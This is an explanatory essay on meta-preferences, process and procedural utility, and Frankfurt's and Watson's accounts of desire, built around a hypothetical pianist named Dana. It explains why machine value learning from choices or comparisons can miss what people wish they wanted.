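# Meta-preferences and second-order values: does human utility have levels, and why does that make values hard to learn?

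## What are meta-preferences, and what could it mean for utility to have levels?

A meta-preference, or second-order preference, is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. For example, a smoker may wish that she did not want cigarettes. Philosophers and economists use the idea to describe people who do what they want but are unhappy with wanting it. The idea also matters for designing machines that learn what their users value, because a machine that learns from the smoker's choices may record that she wants cigarettes but not that she wishes she didn't.

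A hypothetical example helps clarify the distinctions. Dana watches short videos most evenings and wishes she did not want to. She is also learning a piano piece that she finds tedious to practise but satisfying to have learned.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which somebody prefers X to Y. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so Dana can prefer videos to piano practice even if practice is the better use of her evening. It is comparative because it always involves two items, whereas a person can like or want one thing on its own. When the items are things or actions, as in Dana's case, the preference is first-order.

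A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Suppose Dana prefers watching videos to practicing, and practicing to ironing. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Such numbers exist only if her ranking is complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

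To measure how much Dana prefers one thing to another, decision theorists use gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. They set ironing at 0 and videos at 1, then offer her a choice between a guaranteed evening of practice and a gamble that gives her videos if she wins and ironing if she loses. If she is indifferent when the chance of winning is 40 per cent (again an invented figure), practice gets 0.4.

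Modern economists construct utility numbers to fit a person's preferences, not to measure her pleasure. Earlier economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. Under the modern theory, an evening of practice has more utility for someone than an evening of videos she would enjoy more, if she prefers to practice.

A utility function in this sense has no levels, because it is just a list of items with a number assigned to each. Anyone who claims that human utility is hierarchical must therefore be talking about what the items are or where the ranking comes from, and people have meant quite different things by the claim.

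### Three structures that share the name "hierarchy"

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines meta-preferences as people's preferences over what their preferences are or shall be. These include preferences about which of two conflicting wants should win, and what should be given up for it. Dana's meta-preference concerns both what she does in an evening and what she wants to do. She might play the piano while longing for her phone, or play it without that longing. She does the same thing in both cases, but she prefers the evening without the longing. Someone who cared only about which want won would be content with either.

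A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In a 1971 article on second-order desires, summarised in course notes from Pomona College, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug.

In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner lists three things that "the smoker wants to quit" might mean: she would take a pill that stopped her smoking; she has certain emotions and ways of talking about quitting; or, if she were training a very capable AI, she would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. These can conflict. If Dana complained about the videos every morning but refused an equivalent pill, it would be unclear whether she had the meta-preference at all. Steiner thinks the three meanings share a pattern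 but no essence, and that meta-preferences are simply a subset of preferences. If he is right, "meta" describes what a preference is about, without implying that it comes from a deeper part of the person or should count for more.

The piano piece involves a different structure. Dana finds practising tedious, but afterwards she judges what she did and how it turned out, and the judging brings a satisfaction that practising did not. This kind of satisfaction is utility from appraisal, and it usually comes from completion, mastery or meaning. The word "utility" is slightly awkward here, because satisfaction is a feeling and the numbers in a utility function are not. The satisfaction is better understood as one reason Dana ranks the learned piece as high as she does. The structure looks hierarchical because the appraisal is about the activity, though it need not involve her wants.

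Wants can also form chains of means and ends. Dana plays scales to steady her left hand, and she wants a steady left hand so that she can play the piece. Philosophers call a want instrumental if its object is only a means to something else, and intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for itself. The levels in such a chain reflect which wants depend on others. If Dana came to believe that scales do nothing for her left hand, she should stop wanting to play them but still want to play the piece just as much.

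Dana could have any one of these structures without the other two:

- **Means and ends alone.** She charges her phone in the afternoon so that she can watch videos at night. She has no view about whether she ought to want the videos, and a charged battery gives her no sense of achievement.
- **Appraisal alone.** She picks at a piece that someone left on the music stand, with no aim in mind. One day she notices that she can play it through, and she is pleased with herself. The pleasure was never her goal, and she has no opinion about her own wants.
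- **A meta-preference alone.** She dislikes being drawn to the videos. She expects no benefit from losing the taste, and she takes no satisfaction in judging her evenings.

A critic would contest the last case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives an argument that second-order desires are typically instrumental. In its example, a drunken reveller wakes a man at night. The man wants to yell, but he also wants not to act on that desire, because the reveller might throw rocks through his window. His second-order desire is a means of protecting himself from that. Much of what Dana feels could be instrumental in the same way. If she wishes away her taste for videos only because she sleeps badly after them, curing the bad sleep would remove the wish.

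However, the argument shows less than it seems to, because why a person holds a preference is separate from what the preference is about. If Dana holds her wish for the sake of sleep, it is still a wish about her wants, and a machine that recorded only "videos over practice" would still miss it. Also, not all second-order desires are means to something else. The same encyclopedia entry describes realizer desires, whose objects count as instances of some further thing that the person wants. For example, holding back the yell can itself be a way of being civil, rather than something that causes civility later. Dana's wish may be of this sort if being free of the pull of the videos is part of what she means by being her own master. The entry leaves open how often people hold a second-order desire purely for its own sake.

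Writers on AI do not always distinguish these structures. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that human preferences are "layered" into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Instrumental goals belong to a chain of means and ends. Under identity, they place higher-order preferences about which motivations should govern action. They place values above the rest because values are more abstract and more persistent. The psychological research they cite is good evidence that these kinds of motivation exist together and can conflict. It does not follow that a single relation, "higher than", orders all four, since Dana's wish to be rid of a taste, for example, is not a more abstract version of her wish to play scales.

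### Long-term preferences, beliefs and wishes for other people

Dana's trouble differs from a conflict between the short term and the long term, though people often describe it that way. That kind of conflict can arise without any meta-preference. For example, someone might prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50 days. In the standard economic model, the value of a good that arrives after t days is its present value divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is a constant discount rate. Delaying both options by 50 days divides both values by the same amount, so their order cannot change. To fit the apple-eater, psychologists and behavioural economists let the discount rate fall as the delay grows, which is the idea behind hyperbolic discounting. The model then accounts for a person who keeps planning to be patient and keeps giving in, using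 only preferences about apples and when they arrive. Dana may likewise prefer on Sunday that she practise on Thursday, prefer the videos when Thursday comes, and feel no discomfort about wanting either.

To tell the two apart, imagine a week when her piano is away for repair, the videos don't keep her up and she has nothing better to do. Her long-term preference for knowing the piece has no bearing on these evenings. If she still wishes she did not want the videos, that wish is a meta-preference.

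Odysseus is the usual example of long-term preference. He had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens because he expected his later self to want something different. The Stanford Humanities Center's *Preferences among Preferences* adds that Odysseus also wants his preference to change. He does not want to give in to the song, but he wants to want to. His meta-preference favours the temptation and his long-term preference opposes it, so they cannot be the same.

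Beliefs about what is good are harder to separate from meta-preferences, because on one philosophical theory, desiring something is the same as believing it good. If that theory is correct, then once Dana believes it would be good not to want the videos, she already desires not to want them. David Lewis used decision theory to argue against this view. He held that a rational person revises beliefs and desires by different rules, and that treating desires as beliefs leads to inconsistency. Other philosophers have responded by reformulating the theory, and the dispute continues. In everyday cases, the belief and the desire seem easier to tell apart. Dana might read that a taste for short videos is bad for people and believe it without wishing to lose her own taste for them. New evidence could refute that belief in a way that it would not refute a wish.

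A belief can still be the reason for a meta-preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so their preferences are evidence of those things. A machine that listens to Dana would have trouble interpreting "I shouldn't like these so much", because she might be expressing a belief, a meta-preference, or only what she thinks people ought to say.

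Finally, Dana wishes that her brother liked the piano. This is also a preference about a preference, but it creates no conflict within her, and it gives a machine that serves her no reason to treat her own video-watching differently. The definition Franklin and colleagues use covers only a person's preferences about her own preferences, a restriction worth keeping.

### How machines learn what people value

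Value learning means having a machine infer what people value from their choices, ratings or words. A calendar program that stops proposing early meetings because Dana always declines them is a simple example. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "preference learning" for the task of getting an AI system to act according to the preferences of another system, such as a human.

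Most methods of value learning involve a reward function. The term can mean the numerical objective that training pushes a system to increase. For example, a company might give its video recommender one point for every minute that Dana watches. The term can also mean the numbers that a system attributes to a person to describe what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the term in the latter way. It infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour, assuming that she is rational, or "noisily" rational, meaning that she picks better options more often but not always. Suppose Dana watches videos on 25 evenings out of 30 and practises on the other five. A common version of noisy rationality sets the odds of choosing one option over another equal to e raised to the difference between their rewards. Dana's odds of choosing videos over practice are 5 to 1, and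 the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the method assigns videos a reward about 1.6 higher than practice.

Training on human comparisons starts from judgements that people make on request. A chatbot drafts two answers to Dana's question about what to do tonight, one a list of clips and the other a twenty-minute practice plan, and she clicks on the one she prefers. A program learns to score answers from many such clicks, usually with the same formula. If one answer scores one point above another, the predicted chance that a person will choose it is about 73 per cent. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Dana may click because she likes clips or because she wishes she didn't, and the record of her click doesn't show which.

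AI researchers sometimes treat desires, values and preferences as the same thing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility function and reward function as names for an agent's preferences. This does little harm when the aim is to predict another player's next move in a game, but it hides the difficulty in Dana's case, because what she desires at nine in the evening conflicts with what she values.

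Commercial practice has made the difficulty worse. Franklin and colleagues report that recommender systems that use people's ratings have largely fallen out of favour because they predict behaviour less well than systems that learn from behaviour alone. But predicting behaviour is a poor test of whether a system has learned a meta-preference, since Dana's conflicts with her own behaviour. Behaviour alone also cannot show how much of what a person does reflects what she wants and how much is error.

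A learner that assumes people's preferences have one level when they have several can misjudge what they want. It might supply Dana with ever better videos when she wishes she did not want them, offer her a flawless recording of the piece when her satisfaction came from learning it, or keep setting her scales after she no longer needs them for her left hand. A learner that looks for levels can also go wrong by ranking preferences that are merely different. Dana's wish not to want the videos may be faint and her enjoyment of them large, and Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one.

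## Do people value how things are done, and not only what they get?

A flawless recording would give Dana the music without the practice. If all she wants is to hear the piece, she should accept it. If she turns it down, she probably has a process preference, meaning that she cares how the result comes about, apart from the result itself. Economists began studying such preferences rather late. In their review *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, Cassar and Meier write that, with exceptions such as an article about mountain climbing, economists have said relatively little about the desire for meaning.

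### Why anyone climbs a mountain

George Mallory, who died climbing Everest in 1924, said he attempted it "because it's there". In *What's the Value of Mountaineering?*, Moollan uses the remark to ask what the point of climbing is. *Because It Is There*, by the behavioural economist George Loewenstein (1999), takes its title from the remark and draws on what climbers had written about mountaineering to present it as a challenge to utility theory.

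*What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations* (Cole, 2013) summarises Loewenstein's argument. Climbers endure extreme cold, hunger, exhaustion and altitude sickness, and risk frostbite, snow-blindness and death. If people acted only for pleasant sensations, or for the money that buys them, hardly anyone would climb twice. Loewenstein therefore looked for motives that have little to do with consumption.

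Prestige is one motive for climbing mountains, though climbers dislike admitting it and often attach a scientific or humanitarian purpose to an expedition. But prestige is an ordinary outcome, so a climber who wanted nothing else would be content to lie about reaching the summit if everyone believed it.

The lie would not help a climber who wants to impress himself. Economists call this motive self-signalling. A person learns about her own character from what she does, and she cares what she learns. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) begins under the heading "Motivation without causality". An hour of scales tonight does not make Dana disciplined, but it gives her evidence that she already is, and she may play partly to get that evidence. The evidence has to be hard to fake, as a climb is. Someone who joins a gym to feel healthy and then rarely goes soon stops believing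 that she is.

Self-signalling is also the form of utility from appraisal that comes closest to a meta-preference. When Dana picks up her phone instead of practising, part of what she learns about herself is what she wants. This bothers her only because she minds being someone who wants videos. Her bad feeling therefore depends on a preference about her preferences, and it would go away if she stopped holding that preference, even if she watched just as much.

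People have an almost obsessive desire to meet goals they set for themselves. Loewenstein suggests that they use goals to counter their taste for immediate gratification, which would make goals a means to other ends. However, climbers also get "summit fever": they agree on a time to turn back, then carry on past it towards the summit, knowing that it could kill them. This works against the ends the goal was meant to serve, so people seem to have a separate drive to complete goals. It is less clear whether climbers value completion, because they chose the turn-back time themselves when they were calmer, and they might well disown the drive if someone asked them about it at base camp.

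Mastery is the pleasure of doing what one is good at. Skilled activity is absorbing, and a feeling of control helps people tolerate pain and reduces their fear. Climbers appear untroubled by risks they think they can influence, and more afraid of those they can't, such as falling rocks. Even if a difficult traverse and a rockfall carry the same chance of death, climbers apparently view them differently, and a list of outcomes and probabilities would not capture that difference. But climbers may just overrate their skill. In that case they are misjudging the probabilities, and the example is little evidence that they value how things are done.

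Loewenstein bases his account of meaning mostly on what happens after climbers nearly die. Almost all of them wanted to give more time to the people close to them and less to professional and material goals. He thinks coming close to death makes people aware of their mortality and stops them putting off what they already cared about. The climb then provides utility indirectly, by changing what the climber pays attention to afterwards.

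This evidence comes from people who write books about climbing, an unusual group who have reputations to protect and admit that they remember badly. Some noticed that their memory of an expedition changed almost as soon as they reached their objective. Loewenstein suggests that these motives may matter more in mountaineering than elsewhere, though he finds them in everyday life too. His argument is good evidence that the motives exist, but it doesn't show how strong they are.

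Newer research on climbers partly supports this. University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) reports that climbers find their deepest fulfilment in preparation, teamwork and skilful management of risk, and less in the thrill of danger. Walton College's *Why do consumers risk their lives to climb mountains*, on the same research, adds that reaching the summit is not the main source of satisfaction. These findings fit mastery well, but they fit Loewenstein's reading of the memoirs less well in two ways. He found talk of comradeship mostly in the older books, while recent climbers wrote of loneliness and even of friends becoming enemies. Summit fever is also hard to explain if the summit matters so little. Perhaps what moves climbers near the top differs from what they say at home that they value, and a researcher who has evidence of only one will miss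 part of their motivation.

### Lego figures and letter sheets

Unlike a memoir, an experiment can hold the result fixed while varying the process. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid people to do dull work and changed only what happened to the work afterwards.

In their first experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for ten pairs of adjacent s's. The first sheet paid 55 cents, each later sheet paid 5 cents less than the one before, and students could stop whenever they liked. One group wrote their names on each sheet, and the experimenter looked it over and filed it. For a second group, he put each sheet on a tall stack without looking at it, and for a third, he shredded it immediately.

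A student interested only in money and effort should have worked longest for the shredder, since nobody could check the sheets and cheating was easy. The opposite happened:

| What the experimenter did with the sheet | Average sheets completed | Average pay at which students stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and filed it | 9.03 | 14.85 cents |
| Stacked it without looking | 6.77 | 26.14 cents |
| Shredded it | 6.34 | 28.29 cents |

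Almost half of the students whose sheets the experimenter examined kept working until the pay reached zero. The small difference between students whose sheets were stacked and those whose sheets were shredded could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard undergraduates, 20 in each group, built identical 40-piece Lego figures. The first figure took them about ten minutes. They earned $2.00 for it and 11 cents less for each successive figure, down to a minimum of 2 cents. In one group, finished figures accumulated on the desk. In the other, named after Sisyphus, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student built the next, then handed him back the same pieces. Both groups could see a running count of how many figures they had built, so they didn't need the ones on the desk to keep track.

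Students whose figures stayed whole built 10.6 on average, and those in the Sisyphus group built 7.2. The median student stopped at $1.01 in the first group and at $1.40 in the second, so taking the figures apart raised the pay the median student required by about 40 per cent. On average, students in the first group built 3.4 more figures and earned only $2.88 more, or about 85 cents for each extra figure.

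A less famous result from the same experiment matters more for the question of levels. Suppose that having the figure stay whole is worth some fixed amount, m, on top of the pay. If w is the pay for the next figure, t the time it takes and c what a minute is worth to the builder, he should stop when

w + m < c × t

In an invented example, time is worth 10 cents a minute and m is worth 30 cents. A builder who needs 12 minutes per figure stops when the pay per figure falls below $1.20 if the experimenter dismantles his work, and below 90 cents if the experimenter leaves it intact. For a builder who needs 10 minutes, the limits are $1.00 and 70 cents. Leaving the figures intact lowers each builder's limit by 30 cents, and the faster builder's limit is 20 cents lower in both conditions.

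The students did not behave like this. When the figures stayed whole, faster builders made many more, with a correlation of 0.84 between speed and number built. In the Sisyphus group the correlation was 0.25, which was indistinguishable from zero. People speed up as they build, which inflates both correlations, so the researchers recalculated them using only the speed of the first figure. The correlation was then 0.45 when the figures stayed whole and −0.27 in the Sisyphus group, the latter again indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that people doing visibly pointless work become disenchanted and stop weighing time against money at all.

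If they are right, meaning adds to the sum and also changes how much the other items count. That conclusion is tentative because each group had only 20 people. This is the closest these experiments come to showing one kind of value governing another, though a single utility function could still describe it if the function did more than add up the items.

One rival explanation is that the Sisyphus students felt insulted. Taking someone's work apart in front of them is rude, and Ariely and colleagues observe that ordering someone to toil for no reason is the best way to show who is boss. The students might have stopped early because they disliked the treatment, whether or not they cared about finished figures. The experiment with letter sheets counts somewhat against this. Shredding a page unread is surely ruder than stacking it unread, but it made little difference. The large drop came when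 nobody looked at the work. Being ignored is also insulting, though, so the experiments do not cleanly separate wanting one's work to have a point from wanting to be treated decently.

The researchers also paid other people to predict the gap between the two Lego groups. Most got the direction right, but their average guess was about half the true size. People seem to know that this kind of meaning matters but to underestimate how much, so a survey that asked about it might underestimate it too.

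The two experiments used different tasks and support each other. However, *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2024) describes a failed attempt to repeat an experiment by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch on whether evenly spaced deadlines help people finish their work. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. That experiment tested something different, so its failure is no direct evidence against the Lego result, but it does suggest waiting for a larger, independent repeat before putting much weight on the figure of 40 per cent. The wider claim also has other support. Cassar and Meier review a growing number of surveys and experiments in which non-monetary features of work substantially affect satisfaction, productivity and how much people work.

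### Wanting to finish

Lego builders who saw their figures pile up were finishing things, but they were also paid, noticed and left undisturbed. Nunes and Drèze (2006), in *The Endowed Progress Effect*, studied completion more directly. They compared a task of eight steps with a task of ten steps, two of them already done, so both had eight steps left.

Their field experiment took place at a car wash. According to Silicon Canals, customers received 300 loyalty cards at random. Half the cards had eight empty spaces and half had ten spaces with two already stamped, so everyone had to buy eight washes to get a free one. Over nine months, 34 per cent of customers with the pre-stamped card (about 51 people) earned the free wash, against 19 per cent of those with the empty card (28 or 29 people). Customers with the head start also finished sooner.

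Nunes and Drèze attribute the effect to how complete the task seems. A customer with two stamps has already started, while one with an empty card has not. This is good evidence that the appearance of progress changes what people do, but weak evidence that they value completion for itself. Customers may have wanted only the free wash, and the two stamps may have made it seem nearer than it was. To show that customers valued finishing, researchers would have to find them filling cards that earned nothing, or taking pleasure in the full card apart from the wash.

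An app that credited Dana with two imaginary lessons might get her to finish the piece, and she might be grateful. It might just as easily get her to finish a hundred video "challenges" that she never wanted to start. The pull towards completion is the same in both cases, so a record of what people finish is a poor guide to what they were glad to have finished.

### Fair votes, good bosses and other procedures

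Economists use a broader term, procedural utility, for the value that lies in how things happen. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, argue that people value procedures as well as the outcomes they lead to, and that procedures may be an important source of well-being. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, divide procedural utility into three sources: institutions, meaning how a group decides who gets what; activities that people like or dislike for their own sake; and how other people treat them. For example, Dana might want her building to vote on quiet hours even if the landlord would have picked the same ones, enjoy sight-reading even when she isn't working toward a particular piece, and prefer a blunt teacher to a flattering one who gets the same results.

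Work and voting provide some evidence that people value how things are done. Self-employed people report more satisfaction with their jobs than employees do, even after researchers account for earnings and workload, and one explanation is that they enjoy deciding things for themselves. Most voters treat their right to vote as priceless, although one vote hardly ever changes a result. Both findings have other possible explanations. People who start businesses may be more cheerful to begin with, and a voter may care about a duty or a symbol more than about taking part.

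Chlass, Gueth and Miettinen (2014), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, tried to remove such complications in the laboratory. People might prefer a procedure only because it gives them more money or shows that another player meant well. So the researchers designed procedures that had the same expected outcomes, or that carried the same information about the parties' intentions, but differed in other ways. People still preferred some to others, and their preferences were related to how they made moral judgements. This link suggests that the choices came from something stable in the person and were not just noise.

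When people care how an outcome comes about, they may have a real preference or be making a mistake. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* describes experiments in which people could get the same outcome either by acting or by doing nothing. Changing which option required action could reverse their preference. The paper explains this by a "process utility" that people derive from the way they obtain an outcome. Many psychologists would instead call it a framing effect, an error caused by how the choice is worded. Both explanations fit the choices, so choices alone can't show which is right, but a person's reaction on learning that the options were equivalent might. If she still wants to have acted, she has a process preference, whereas if she no longer minds which option she gets, her original preference was a mistake.

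### What a signal at a subgoal would show

Brain research might seem to offer a quick way to answer this question. If the brain responds with something like reward each time a person completes part of a task, perhaps the parts have value of their own, and the levels of utility exist in the brain itself.

The idea comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which programmers split a long task into subtasks. A program that controls a delivery van might have one routine for getting to the depot and another for getting from there to the customer. The program earns reward only when the parcel arrives. If the routines learned only from that reward, they would learn slowly, because a perfect trip to the depot followed by a wrong turn would earn nothing. So programmers give each routine a pseudo-reward when it reaches its own subgoal.

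*A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* refers to two studies that looked for counterparts of this machinery. One used a modified delivery task to search for pseudo-reward signals when a subtask ends. The other used a layered gambling task to search the brain for separate error signals, one for each level of the task, occurring at the same time. (An error signal here is the difference between the reward that a learner expected and the reward that came.)

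If such signals exist, they would show that the brain tracks progress at more than one level, which is a real kind of hierarchy, but not that anyone values the subgoal for itself. Programmers use pseudo-reward to train the program's routines, but they leave it out of the total that the whole program is supposed to increase. Otherwise, the van could collect more reward by driving in and out of the depot all day than by delivering anything. A learner can therefore have a signal at every subgoal and still value subgoals only for what they lead to.

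A test of value would have to involve a choice. For example, a driver could be offered two routes of the same length and pay, one of which reaches the depot early and the other late. If he is indifferent, he places no value on reaching the depot in itself, whatever his brain does when he gets there. If he gives up some pay to pass through more depots, he does value reaching them. Similarly, Dana's brain may register the end of every scale, even though she plays scales only for the sake of her left hand.

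### Gratification

An AI alignment researcher has proposed a separate category, "gratification", for small preferences about how one does things, and gives examples from his own life. He likes to win games by finding an ingenious new use of the rules, but does not much want to win through a loophole. When a group he belongs to finds a great solution, he would prefer it to be his, or a small variation on his. He likes to understand a mathematical result for himself even when he fully trusts that it is correct. He sometimes still avoids cracks in the pavement and has little rituals with certain foods.

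Without these details, the game would still be won, the theorem would still be true, and the food would still get eaten. He defines a gratification as a preference about the details of a process, rather than its outcome, from which a person derives some value.

He admits that gratifications overlap with preferences and enjoyment. A gratification is a preference, but it concerns how the world comes to be a certain way, while the standard example of a preference is a wish for the world to be that way. A gratification usually brings some enjoyment, but the enjoyment can be slight and is tied to the particular thing that caused it. He keeps the category separate because people accept a less efficient route to the result, and less pleasure than they could have had, in order to do the thing their own way. He came to the idea by asking what people would lose if they became perfectly efficient. He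 reasoned that if they would lose something, they must have had a preference that nobody had counted.

That is a good argument for counting gratifications, but a weaker one for treating them as a new basic kind of value. An economist could reply that "I solved it" and "somebody solved it" are different outcomes. That reply concerns how to describe outcomes, which is part of the question of whether one utility function can represent everything a person values. The category is still useful in practice, because most gratifications depend on the person's own part in the process. Dana wants to practise the piece herself. An assistant that finishes a task for someone can therefore achieve exactly what they asked for and remove what they liked about it.

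People also easily give up the gratification of doing things their own way when a lot depends on the result, and take the quickest route instead. Dana normally prefers to work out fingerings herself, but she may copy one from a video if she has a recital on Friday. Someone who observed her only that week would conclude that she has no such preference. People differ, too, about which methods are gratifying and which are empty. For example, players may disagree about whether a tactic is a clever use of the rules or just a trick.

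A gratification is not in itself a meta-preference. A walker who avoids cracks in the pavement has a preference about where to put his feet. That preference becomes part of a hierarchy of preferences only if he also has a view about the habit, for instance if he finds it childish and wishes he could stop.

### Is it all just pleasure?

A hedonist would object that climbers and pianists are after pleasure like everyone else, because finishing, mastery and thinking well of oneself all feel good. On this view, they have merely chosen a harder way to get pleasure.

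Separating two meanings of "utility" helps to test this. Experienced utility is how good or bad a person's life feels, moment by moment, added up over time. Decision utility, the sense modern economists use, is the weight an option has in the person's choices. Hedonists claim that decision utility follows experienced utility, or at least the experienced utility people expect.

The claim may sometimes be true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of Dana's 20 practice sessions feels like −2 and the evening when she first plays the whole piece feels like +10. Her total is −30, so she seems to have wanted something other than pleasure. But if playing the piece afterwards adds +1 on each of 50 evenings, the total rises to +20, and the hedonist is right about her. To test the claim, one has to add up the good and bad feelings over the whole period, including years of looking back with satisfaction,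 and not just count the tedium of practice or the cold on the mountain.

As Cole explains, people judge a past experience largely by its best or worst moment and by how it ended, and its length has little influence. Three weeks of misery that finish on a summit can therefore leave a happy memory. This suggests a hedonist explanation, that climbers go back because they misremember past climbs and so expect pleasure. But on that explanation they do not get the pleasure, so their decisions do not match their experience, and "it is all more pleasure" is false of what they actually go through. The explanation can partly account for climbers who knew that their memories were unreliable and went back anyway, since knowing about an illusion does not always dispel it.

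A better test removes the difference in feeling. Suppose Dana is offered, in advance, an electric piano that silently corrects wrong notes, and is promised that she will forget the offer. She would play badly, hear herself play well and feel exactly as proud as if she had learned the piece. If she wanted only the feeling, she should accept, because the piano provides it with much less tedium. If she refuses, she wants to have learned the piece. Her refusal would be hard to describe as maximising pleasure, even though the thought of deceiving herself is unpleasant now, because that discomfort lasts only a moment and the piano would spare her 20 evenings of scales. Some people would probably refuse, and others would happily take the piano.

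The hedonist can also widen the idea of reward. Ainslie argues that the brain creates much of its own reward, and that memory and fantasy must produce some to compete for a person's attention. People often call this reward an emotion when it is conspicuous. He also counts as reward any motivation with little emotional quality, which people describe in words such as "importance". This may be a good theory of motivation, and it easily covers Dana's refusal of the piano, since having really learned the piece is important to her. But once reward includes motives that hardly feel like anything, the theory is about decision utility and no longer supports the claim that people seek pleasure.

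The experiments leave this dispute open because most of them measured choices. Ariely and colleagues recorded when students stopped building, which shows how much they valued the work but not how it felt. Surveys of job satisfaction come closer to measuring feeling, but a person's rating of her job reflects both how it feels and how she judges it.

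## When is a desire truly a person's own?

Dana's taste for videos is hers in the plain sense that she has it. But when she complains that it got the better of her again last night, she talks as though it were something separate from her that she was struggling against. Philosophers say that a person identifies with a desire when it is her own in a stronger sense, so that she does what she really wants when she acts on it. They disagree about what identification consists of.

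The modern debate began with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits the article with renewing attention to the question of when an action or a state of mind belongs to a person. Gary Watson, an early critic, later edited *Free Will* (1982), a collection that contains both the article and his reply. There he also added a second thought about his own position, discussed below.

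### Desires about desires

Many animals have desires and make choices, and some seem to deliberate, but Frankfurt thinks only people have second-order desires. He uses "desire" broadly, so a person can have one without feeling anything, without knowing about it, or while sincerely denying it.

He uses "will" narrowly, to mean the desire that moves a person, or would move her, all the way to acting. Her will can differ from what she intends. Dana may firmly intend to practise tonight, but if she picks up her phone and watches videos instead, her will is the desire to watch videos.

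"She wants to want it" can then mean that she wants only to have the desire, or that she wants it to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The doctor who wished to feel an addict's craving wanted only to have it, and he may have no desire for the drug at all. But a man who wants his desire to concentrate to keep him at his work must already have that desire, because otherwise he could not coherently want it to prevail.

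Dana has a second-order volition if she wants the desire she acts on to be her desire to practise. Her wish not to long for her phone while she plays is a second-order desire but not a volition.

Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are what make someone a person. He calls a creature with desires but no such volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes behave like them. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act. Second-order volitions need not be moral, and Frankfurt allows that a person may form them capriciously, so he cannot say that they count for more than other desires because they are wiser.

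### Three addicts

Frankfurt compares addicts who have the same physical condition and who will all certainly give in to it.

An unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he satisfies a desire of his own, and nobody has forced him. Yet it makes sense for him to say that he took it against his will, because he had sided with his desire to refrain and withdrawn from his desire for the drug.

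The wanton addict may have the same pair of conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which prevails, so he cannot win or lose the struggle between them. Since the two men have the same first-order desires and do the same thing, Frankfurt attributes the difference between them to the second-order volition. This comparison is the core of his case, and it shows that ownership depends on more than which first-order desires a person has and how strong they are. But the additional factor need not be a higher-order desire, because the two men could also differ in what they think is worth doing.

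Frankfurt's last addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore his craving if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he also wants the craving to move him, and either that or his physical addiction would be enough to make it do so. A desire can thus be someone's own even if he could not get rid of it. If Dana came to love her evenings of videos, she might find her phone as hard to put down as she does now, but on this account the desire that kept her watching would be hers.

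### Watson's objection

In his reply, *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. Suppose Dana wants her desire to practise to prevail, but would also like to be an easygoing person who does whatever is fun. These second-order desires conflict. If a third-order desire has to settle which is really hers, the same question arises about that desire, and the levels could continue without end. Frankfurt had noticed this, and wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from adding levels forever.

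Watson's other point is that a second-order desire is only another desire, which would matter even if everyone stopped at two levels. When Dana wants videos and also wants that desire not to move her, she has two conflicting desires. The second is about the first, but that does not explain why it has any authority or why it should count as her side of the conflict.

### Valuing and desiring

Watson replaces the division between higher and lower desires with one between valuing and desiring. He takes this distinction from Plato and contrasts it with David Hume's view. For Hume, a person uses reason to work out how likely outcomes are and how to get the ones she ranks highest, but the ranking comes from her passions. For Plato, she also uses reason to decide what is good, and judging something good is already a way of wanting it. Other wants, such as those that come with hunger and anger, arise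 and persist whether or not she thinks their objects are good.

The division concerns where a want comes from, not what it is for. One person wants to eat because she is hungry, and another because she thinks she needs the nourishment. Trouble arises when the two sources conflict. A squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that his other concerns outweigh. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they value it.

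Watson describes two men to show the difference. One chooses celibacy as the more fulfilling life but thinks he is giving up something good. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. Dana could ask herself whether giving up videos would be a loss, even a small one. If so, she values them, but her desire is out of proportion to that value. If not, the videos have no place in her ranking. Her wish not to want them fits either answer, so someone who knew only about the wish could not tell which was true.

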